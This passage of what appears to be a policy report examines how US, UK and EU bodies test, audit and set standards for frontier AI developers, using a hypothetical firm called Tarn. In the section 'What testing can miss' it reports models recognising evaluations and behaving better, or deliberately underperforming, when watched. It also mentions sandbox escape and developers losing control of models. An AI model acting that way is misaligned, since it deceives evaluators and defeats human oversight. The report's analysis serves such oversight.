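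Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre is also now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but bills and proposals from the summer of 2026 use its old name.

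An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up another voluntary route for testing, limited to cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. President Trump put off signing in May, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

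Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early to improve their own or others' security. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval.

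The order therefore uses measured capability, unlike the state laws, which use compute, but it measures only hacking. If Tarn-5 were mediocre at hacking, the order wouldn't cover it, even if the virology result showed that it could walk a novice through making a virus.

Outsiders can't judge how well the tests work. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A published test for dangerous hacking could help attackers and developers who want to train their models for it, which is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the rules for taking part.

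The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff and don't depend on developers' money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, and the process gives the government at most 30 days.

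In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Obernolte to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The version in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep testing voluntary and give the director no power to make or enforce rules. The director could choose whether to publish an evaluation, and the law would expire after five years.

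The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice the centre's current budget. It lets the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the Vice President's. Obernolte himself called the money "insufficient". He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the limit on experts, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures.

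A less noticed clause would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer's related activities on the basis of information the developer gives the centre. This should make companies more willing to share unflattering results. It could also mean that if Tarn told the centre about its virology trial, California's attorney general couldn't use that information against Tarn. Voluntary testing may need some such protection, but it would make it harder for governments to act on the dangers that testing finds.

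Several senators want to go further. A bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run mandatory evaluations. In an October 2026 letter, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). They also asked for stricter tests of whether models can escape a sandbox, the isolated computer environment where developers test them.

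### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute has more money than CAISI, and OpenAI's account of the safeguards testing shows that the institute can get unusually deep access. But it has no statutory power to demand a model, so its access depends on developers' cooperation. Developers probably cooperate because the institute's staff are good and because they want to stay on good terms with a government.

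Unlike both institutes, the EU's AI Office has the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can do so when the developer's information is not enough to establish compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

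The power is better suited to investigating a model than to screening every release. Article 92 doesn't require a developer to wait for the AI Office's tests before putting a model on the market. The Act leaves routine evaluation to the developer, so Tarn would have to run its virology trial under EU law too. The AI Office could then check the result if it had doubts.

### A mandatory test that can't stop a release

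In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework centered on a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI did not finish by a deadline set by law, whether for lack of staff or hardware or for other reasons, the developer could release the model without penalty.

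There are good reasons for this design. An agency that can block releases needs reliable tests, and Tarn's first trial shows how easily a reasonable test can give an unclear answer. A deadline stops an underfunded agency from holding up a harmless product indefinitely. If CAISI answers informally to the White House, a veto could let a president delay a company he disliked. Khan acknowledges the value of not placing "a single government censor" between a company and its users.

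Her main objection is that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and a CAISI team needs six weeks to evaluate each one. One team can complete about eight evaluations a year, so two teams would finish 16 of the 30. The other 14 models could be released without government testing. The problem would be worse if rivals launched at about the same time, because the queue would be longest just before those releases.

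OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this objection. It would impose the requirement only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI asks Congress for permanent funding and faster hiring. But capacity can shrink, as CAISI's did during 2026. If a budget cut left CAISI unable to test a model by the deadline, the developer could skip the test.

Khan also doubts that disclosure is enough for the worst risks. A developer could read a warning that its model gave real help with a biological weapon, publish a reply and release the model the same day. The developer might be held liable after a disaster, but that couldn't undo the harm. She thinks disclosure and liability together are workable for less severe dangers.

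She suggests either matching CAISI's funding to the number of models it must test or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The extension seems the better default because it would still prevent indefinite delay and would give CAISI a chance to finish a test that had turned up something worrying on the last day. The law should also start the testing period only when CAISI has full access to the model. Otherwise a developer could use up the time by handing over the version without safeguards three weeks late.

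Neither change would let CAISI stop the release of a model that failed its tests. That would require a separate legal power to restrict releases and someone accountable for using it.

### What testing can miss

A model that recognises it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform below its real ability. METR found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was being tested, and at least once correctly guessed that METR had created the test. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the technical report published with the model, Anthropic reported that in some cases the model misbehaved more often after internal signals linked to recognising a test were suppressed.

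This is a strong argument for giving outside evaluators more than ordinary user access. Evaluators who see only a model's answers can't tell whether it is behaving well just because it is being tested. Reading its reasoning helps, at least while the reasoning reflects what drives the answer, and access to the model's internal workings lets evaluators run experiments like Anthropic's. Brundage and colleagues found that such access remained highly limited at the end of 2025.

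Results also go out of date. If Tarn connects its model to a web browser or trains it further, customers are no longer using the system that the volunteers tried. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and that companies often update systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them. They want evaluators to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Repeating a trial with 240 volunteers after each update would be impractical, but automated tests could run on every version, and the full trial could be repeated only after changes that the rules had defined in advance as major.

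Some dangers have no accepted test to repeat. Khan cites loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop the missing measurements with help from developers. That help is hard to avoid because much of the expertise is inside the companies, but whoever designs the measure of self-improvement largely decides how much of it counts as dangerous. As safeguards, Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

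A test before public release can also come too late, because the developer may already have used the model internally for months. OpenAI's proposal would cover internal use with periodic reviews by certified private assessors, separate from the CAISI gate. CAISI's voluntary agreements already allow it to test unreleased models, but the developer decides when to hand one over. A rule could instead require an evaluation when a developer first gives a new model broad access to the company's systems. That moment would be harder for outsiders to observe than a product launch, so the rule would depend on the company's internal records and on employees willing to report a breach.

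## Who judges whether a developer's safety framework is good enough?

Tarn's safety framework let it rely on filters that testers got past in an afternoon. Tarn had followed its own rule, so the problem was the rule itself. No American frontier AI law in force makes anyone outside the company responsible for correcting it.

### What a framework contains

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company published a framework that September. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks.

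A typical framework starts with categories of risk, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Coverage beyond those varies a good deal. Meta's policy covered cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's added harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

For each category, most frameworks set one or more capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do for the risk to become severe. Evaluations show whether a model has reached a threshold. Crossing one triggers two kinds of safeguards. One kind limits what users can get from the model, as Tarn's filters and identity checks do. The other protects the weights from theft, and companies promise to guard against more sophisticated thieves as their models become more dangerous.

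Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. A commitment to halt development matters more if the danger comes from theft or internal use, since holding back a release prevents neither. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

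The company itself decides whether it has met these conditions. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group approves the threat models behind the thresholds. All twelve policies mention some form of internal or external oversight, but executives still make the decision if an outside adviser can only comment.

### Two companies, two thresholds

The biological thresholds in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks, as of December 2025, show how much discretion developers have in setting them. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the wording may have changed since.

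OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI measures that assistance against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's first threshold covers a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to add "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

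Under OpenAI's wording, Tarn's virology trial would nearly settle whether the company had to add safeguards. Volunteers with Tarn-5 finished the laboratory work twice as often as those without it, so people could still argue only about what counts as "meaningful" and how well a harmless virus stands in for a dangerous one. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the trial would be only one input, because expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how many could obtain the materials and how far the virus would spread. Two honest companies could therefore get the same test result, and only one might conclude that it had to add safeguards.

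Both companies chose a baseline that excludes today's chatbots. This is stricter than comparing a new model with rivals' current products. A company that made that comparison could find that each release added very little, even as the help available to a novice grew every year.

The same level name can also mean different things at different developers. Microsoft's top level, "critical", includes a model that significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person making and delivering a known weapon. OpenAI places help for novices one level lower and reserves "Critical" for models that help experts create highly dangerous new threats or that can make a biological threat without human intervention. Microsoft describes its levels in words because it wants flexibility while the science is at an early stage, whereas xAI relies heavily on numerical test scores.

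### From published promises to binding standards

California's SB 53 applies the least outside judgement. A large developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", among other things, and must then do what it has described. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law sets no minimum standard for how good a framework must be. On the group's reading, a company could publish a framework admitting that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks. Nor would the law require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already on sale. A large company is unlikely to publish such an embarrassing framework, but it could easily reach a similar result with vague language.

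The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, according to the same group. It required developers to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The law the governor signed is closer to California's.

The EU's Code of Practice gives officials grounds to dispute a developer's framework. Companies that sign it commit to defining "appropriate" tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so a developer always has its next threshold in writing before a model gets there. The company chooses the tiers, but the AI Office assesses whether signatories fulfil their commitments, and it could ask Microsoft, for instance, how it measures a "meaningful uplift". How strictly the office will interpret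 these commitments is uncertain because its enforcement powers are new.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. The requirements would have to address everything on the bill's list, which includes risk thresholds, decisions on release and internal use, outside assessment of safeguards, the security of weights and internal governance. Like California's law, the list calls for information about how a developer does each of these things. The effect would depend largely on how strict the Under Secretary made the requirements. A regulation could require every developer to set a biological risk threshold at a given level, or it could require only a brief description of how the developer handles biological risk.

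The bill as introduced also has a drafting gap. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes frameworks "conforming to" the minimum requirements, but the House text requires developers to satisfy only the statutory list and doesn't mention the regulations at that point. A court would probably treat the regulations as binding anyway, but one added sentence would remove the doubt.

For very large developers, a licensed IVO would judge governance and monitoring as well as the framework and safeguards. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would carry out any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion of that response. If the IVO later concluded that new information undermined a favourable finding, it would have to file a supplementary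 report within a week.

Suppose Tarn grew large enough to need an IVO, and the IVO told it to replace its filters. The bill refers to "corrective action obligations", but its section on IVOs never requires developers to make the corrections. Tarn would have to reply on time and truthfully, but it could reply that it intended to keep the filters, and the IVO would record its disagreement. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might create the missing duty. However, that phrase appears among the rules for verifiers and may apply only to them. Without such a duty, an adverse opinion would pressure Tarn mainly through publicity, because Tarn would have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment. But if the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

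Some senators have considered a more open-ended standard, known as a "duty of care". They were debating whether to let the Secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A duty of care spares officials from writing technical rules in advance and can keep up with new safeguards. But a developer may not learn what counts as reasonable until an official or a court disagrees with it.

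In the most demanding designs, the government writes the standards. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked for standards that are "mandatory, binding, and enforceable". Under such standards, an official could tell Tarn which capabilities require which safeguards, and Tarn's framework would serve only to explain how it complied.

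### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards would satisfy an IVO only if they were "adequate to ensure" that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

Suppose that Tarn-5, with its filters on, has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is one death a year:

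1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1

To set deaths against commercial benefits, the IVO needs a price for a life. If it uses $10 million, which is in the region of the figures that US agencies use for safety rules, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Tarn estimates that the model is worth $2 billion a year to its customers. The benefit is 200 times the risk, so Tarn passes. Other assumptions give these results:

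| Yearly chance of disaster | Deaths in the disaster | Expected deaths a year | Expected loss a year | Result against a $2 billion benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | $10 million | Pass |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 | $1 billion | Pass |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 | $10 billion | Fail |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 10 | $100 million | Pass |

Tarn would still pass at a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people, and at anything below 1 in 50. Nobody would license a chemical plant with that level of risk. But if the virus could kill 10 million people, Tarn would fail even at the original probability of 1 in 10,000.

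No test that Tarn has run can establish which of these rows is right. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 might come from a chain of four figures. Ten people a year seriously try to use the model for an attack, and one in ten gets past the filters. The model raises their chance of success in the laboratory by 20 percentage points. One success in 2,000 leads to a disaster:

10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 1/2,000 = 1/10,000

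Only the 0.2 comes from an experiment, and its uncertainty range is 9 to 31 percentage points. The other three figures are guesses. Suppose the disaster would kill 10,000 people. If all three guesses are ten times too low, the yearly chance is about 1 in 10 and Tarn fails the test. If all three are ten times too high, the chance is 1 in 10 million and Tarn passes by a very wide margin.

The benefits are even easier to inflate. Tarn might add that the model has a 1% chance of leading to a drug that saves 60,000 lives a year. That is an expected 600 lives saved a year, enough on its own to offset a 6% yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The IVO might find the claim far-fetched, but it would struggle to show that the chance was only 0.01%.

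The definitions favour the developer as well. Only catastrophic risks count against a model, so a series of separate accidents that each killed 40 people and did little damage to property would not count. The bill puts no such limit on the benefits, and it does not specify what to compare them with. Compared with an older, safer model that could do 95% of the same work, Tarn-5 would add only $100 million a year, and the model with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster would fail the test. The test also requires nothing more of the developer once the benefits outweigh the risks. Tarn would not have to spend $1 million on a better filter that cut the risk by 90%, although a duty to take reasonable steps would probably require it.

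Benefits are still worth considering, because a model that finds flaws in hospital software before criminals do may prevent disasters, and a rule based only on danger would leave that out. An IVO could also read "ensure" strictly and pass a model only if its benefits outweighed its risk on pessimistic assumptions. The Under Secretary could impose this reading through the regulations the bill requires, which must set minimum requirements for assessments. Those regulations could also set the value assigned to a life and the model used for comparison. Otherwise each IVO would apply the methods proposed in its licence application, and the same model could pass with one IVO and fail with another.

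### A fixed limit or a capability threshold

A fixed limit on risk would not take a model's benefits into account. A regulator might require developers to keep the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people below 1 in 100,000. Tarn-5, at 1 in 10,000, would exceed that limit tenfold, whatever benefits Tarn expected from its drug research. With such a limit, a public body would also have decided openly how much risk to tolerate.

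But the regulator would need the same probability that the IVO couldn't measure. Aviation authorities can use numerical limits because they have decades of data on flights and failed parts. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and a developer that needs a number below the limit can usually find assumptions that produce it. A limit for each model also lets the total risk grow as the number of models increases. If fifty models each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 1 in 200.

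A capability rule, such as Tarn's 15-point mark for extra safeguards, is based on something testers can observe. Most companies' own frameworks already work in roughly this way. The rule would still have to deal with unclear results such as Tarn's. It could treat a model as over the threshold unless the whole range of plausible results falls below it, which would also give developers a reason to run larger trials.

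A developer can meet such a rule without showing that the remaining risk is tolerable. The 15-point threshold is somebody's guess, a model that scores 14 needs no extra safeguards, and a danger that nobody listed has no threshold. The rule must also specify how well the safeguards have to work. Tarn would have passed a rule that only required filters, but would have failed one that required filters a skilled team can't defeat in 200 hours.

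For now, capability thresholds are a better basis for a binding standard than estimates of risk. Two assessors who run the same trial should get similar answers, which can't be expected when they estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic. Risk estimates are still useful for deciding where to set the thresholds, and the Code of Practice allows for this by letting signatories add risk estimates to tiers based on capabilities.

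### Who should write the standard?

Developers know their models best, and they can change a framework faster than an agency can change a regulation. By December 2025, Google DeepMind was on the third version of its framework and OpenAI on its second. The FRONTIER Act's regulations would go through the usual federal process of public notice and comment. If revising a standard took a year, developers could release several generations of models in the meantime.

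CSIS found that the two industry-led frameworks in its comparison, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic, had the lightest requirements. It thinks this is because companies want room to make decisions that suit their own products and business models, not because they want to do as little as possible about safety. Legislatures have largely accommodated them. The strictest state bills failed, and the more modest ones that became law match what companies already do. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave out SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

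The organisations that wrote to the Senate think this gives companies far too much say. They cite the summer's incidents involving AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers, and argue that developers haven't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Their argument would apply even if developers acted in good faith. A developer may know more than anyone about how its filters work, but that doesn't give it special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. It also gains from the release, while most of the possible victims of an outbreak have no part in the decision.

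Defenders of self-written frameworks reply, with good reason, that a bad official standard can be worse than none. An agency with few specialists may write a standard that is vague or wrong. If a regulation requires only "filters", Tarn can say after a disaster that it complied, and its engineers have less reason to look for anything better. CAISI's troubles during 2026 make this a practical worry.

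The critics can answer that companies also change their own standards, and do so when it suits them. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that under SB 53 a developer can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to justify a significant change publicly, but they could do so up to 30 days after making it. An agency that lacks expertise can draw on the companies' expertise. The group suggests that regulators could turn the best practices in companies' existing commitments into minimum requirements for everyone, with power to update them. This seems right for safeguards that several developers already use. It would help less with new dangers, for which there is no established practice to copy.

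Some developers accept outside judgement. A senior OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory third-party safety reviews in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for improvements. Such a review leaves open who sets the standard that the reviewer applies, and the letter's signatories would not compromise on that point.

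A law that only enforces promises also gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose Tarn commits to six weeks of outside testing before each release, and a rival commits to "testing as appropriate". Both release a model after two weeks. Under SB 53, Tarn has broken the law and faces a penalty, while the rival, which was no more careful, has complied. Tarn's lawyers will advise it to copy the rival's wording. Public criticism discourages this, since researchers can compare published frameworks and embarrass a company that weakens its own. But the criticism has to matter more to the company than the legal advice, and vague wording attracts less attention than a broken promise.

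Requiring safety frameworks to have minimum contents would solve part of the problem. Tarn and its rival would both have to name a threshold and describe their tests, but either could set the threshold so high that no model was likely to reach it for years. An IVO should notice this. But a developer in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier would have only a compliance audit, and the auditor would correctly find that the company had never crossed its own threshold.

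## Who checks that developers do what they say?

Tarn makes three claims about itself, and each needs different evidence. It tells customers that its filters block dangerous virology requests on every account. It says that only 40 employees can reach the weights of Tarn-5. It also says that its release committee studied the second virology trial before approving the launch, as its framework requires.

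Anyone with an account can test the claim about filters by sending forbidden questions to Tarn-5, but the answers show only how the model behaves on that account. To confirm the claim, someone would have to compare every account's settings with the approved ones, then send test requests through a selection of accounts. Tarn's engineers or an auditor with access to the company's systems can do this, but a customer or a state official can't.

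To check a developer's claim about who can access its model's weights, a verifier needs records of who has permission to open the storage that holds them, and logs of who has opened it. The list of people with permission isn't enough, because the people who run the data centre may be able to copy the weights without being on it. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, can look for other ways in. Their results would help thieves, so the public will never see most of them.

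Documents are least useful for checking the claim about the committee. Minutes may show that it received the trial report on Monday and approved the release on Tuesday, but not whether anyone read the report or whether executives had already promised investors a launch date. Dated drafts and internal messages help, but an auditor also has to interview the people who were there, and some of them may have left or may fear for their jobs.

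### A compliance audit, step by step

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor to check its conduct against its framework. The developer would have to hire the auditor within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of becoming large if that came later, and again every year. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

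The auditor would need experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and would have to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches". There are few such approaches, and Brundage and colleagues found that standards for outside assessment of frontier AI were still at an early stage at the end of 2025. The first auditors would therefore have to work out many of their own methods.

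The developer would have to give the auditor timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of anything it had published under the Act. But the developer could make the auditor read files on its premises and forbid notes and copies. Without notes, the auditor would struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. For the IVOs that assess very large developers, the bill allows only reasonable restrictions, narrowly tailored to protect confidential business information, and the IVO must report any material limit on its access. The section on compliance audits has neither safeguard, although the auditor would have to describe the information reviewed.

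Then the auditor has to choose what to examine. Suppose Tarn has 2,000 business customers and its engineers have switched off the filters for one. An auditor who checks 50 accounts at random has a 2.5% chance of finding that account. Even if the filters were off for 20 customers, the auditor would have about a 60% chance of missing all of them. Tarn's auditor caught the breach because she got the settings of all 2,000 accounts and compared them by computer with the list of approved exceptions. She couldn't have done that with access to documents alone.

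She must then describe whether Tarn has "substantially complied" with its framework, a phrase the bill doesn't define. Tarn kept its filters on for 99.95% of its business customers, but if the remaining customer resells Tarn-5 to 300,000 people, the breach is far more serious than it looks from that figure. The report would have to describe and explain any material deviation and recommend ways to improve compliance.

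The developer must comply fully, not just "substantially", so a favourable audit wouldn't protect Tarn from a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If the filters were off for 100 days, Tarn could owe up to $100 million, which gives it a strong reason to argue with the auditor before she signs.

The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, the procedures that are supposed to make staff follow the framework. The auditor would ask why one engineer could turn off a filter without a colleague's approval, and why nobody noticed. She would also ask whether the executive responsible for the framework had the power to refuse the customer. This assessment may be the most useful part of the audit, because Tarn can restore one customer's filters in a minute but will have more breaches if its approval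 procedure stays weak.

The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The report also lists the staff involved, any conflicts of interest and the methods used. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets, details of its security and safeguards, and anything whose release would endanger public safety or national security, but it must justify its redactions.

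The bill is inconsistent about which officials can read the full report. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to a redacted version on request. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which seems to include the audit. The Attorney General, who would have to take Tarn to court, has no right to an unredacted copy. Both officials can obtain unredacted IVO reports, and either can have an excessive redaction in the public version reviewed. The bill could apply the same rules to compliance audits.

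### Who has to hire an auditor now?

None of the frontier AI laws in force requires a yearly outside audit of a developer's compliance with its framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers only to describe and disclose their use of outside evaluators, and New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an audit either. Illinois's SB 315 requires one from January 2028, but the FRONTIER Act would displace that duty if Congress passed it as written.

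The EU's Code of Practice commits signatories to outside testing of their models, with exceptions. Signatories mainly check their own adherence to the framework, although the AI Office can follow up. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that some people read the AI Act and the Code as implying a need for what are essentially independent auditors. That reading relies partly on the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, but those rules don't establish a yearly audit of a frontier developer's conduct.

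California has started to set up state oversight of AI evaluators and auditors but doesn't yet require frontier developers to use them. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills that month, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Another law he signed does require outside audits, but for child safety in companion chatbots.

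Some developers have also promised to accept outside checks. On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Lau and colleagues report that participating companies promise to set up internal controls and special oversight teams, hire outside auditors and let an independent committee examine the auditors' findings. Earlier that month Anthropic had promised outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment. These promises could create demand for auditors well before 2028. Their value depends on terms that a statute would normally fix, such as whether an auditor can publish a finding that the company dislikes.

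### How much confidence can an audit give?

"Independently audited" can describe three weeks of testing or several years of close supervision. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could also be highly confident that its safeguards are terrible.

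| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
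| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety-related communications, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the hardware itself, unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

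Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI because it matches the best current practice, so companies could adopt it at once. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. That group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time.

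The difference between these two levels matters especially for compliance. A level 1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. According to Brundage and colleagues, such an auditor can't detect gaps between the paperwork and what staff do. At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff about how they make decisions, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Tarn's auditor needed that kind of access to catch the missing filters. A law that required a compliance audit but accepted level 1 would therefore leave most compliance unchecked.

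Levels 3 and 4 need tools that don't yet exist in a usable form. One is compute accounting, which means tracking what a company's chips have been doing in order to rule out secret training runs. Suppose Tarn has 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and that it gets 40% of that speed in practice. Over a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, they perform:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) = 6.3 × 10^26 operations

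If Tarn's records account for 90% of this, the remaining 10% is 6.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model at six times the EU threshold. Sloppy records could easily leave a gap of that size, so the auditor couldn't tell bad bookkeeping from a hidden model. Level 3 would need detailed logs with cryptographic proof of which training runs produced which models.

Level 4 would have to work even against a company, or a country, that was determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. Inspectors would visit without warning and take some chips apart to look for tampering. In January 2026 they wrote that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

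At the end of 2025, most practice was below even level 1. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors focused on what models could do and paid little attention to safety culture or how companies managed risk. Developers' reports sometimes didn't name the evaluators, so nobody could ask those evaluators what they had done. Besides METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, the paper cites an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss as an encouraging early example.

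By July 2026 companies had published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. It credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. The embedded evaluators who were promised in September could go further than level 2 if they stayed for years and could look wherever they chose. If they could see only the projects the company selected, they might learn little more than a level 1 auditor.

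### What an audit of one model misses

An auditor who studies only Tarn-5, the product on sale, can assess it correctly and still misjudge the risks at Tarn. The company also has unfinished models, versions adapted for particular customers and a research model that writes much of the company's code. The research model may have no virology filters and may have permission to change the company's software. It has the most power to cause trouble inside the company, and a good result for Tarn-5 provides no evidence about its safety.

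Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which an auditor treats one part of a company as if it represented the whole. They give several other examples. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may do the same work in small steps when another program directs it. Conversely, strong controls may keep a worrying model fairly safe. A company can also protect its public product well but leave exposed the systems where it stores its model weights. At least two frontier developers have already had research-related secrets stolen.

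For these reasons the paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Knowing who wrote a safety report, and what that person stood to gain from an early release, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. Its compliance audit covers the framework for all of a developer's frontier models and the controls over staff. But if the framework barely covers internal use, the auditor will have little to check in that area.

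A yearly audit is also slow to catch changes. If engineers switch off a filter the day after the auditor leaves, outsiders may not learn of it for a year, plus up to 30 days before publication. Monthly full audits would be expensive and would mostly repeat the same interviews. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would study governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings continuously. An automatic comparison of Tarn's 2,000 accounts could run every night and alert the auditor to any unapproved exception.

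### False statements, inspections and whistleblowers

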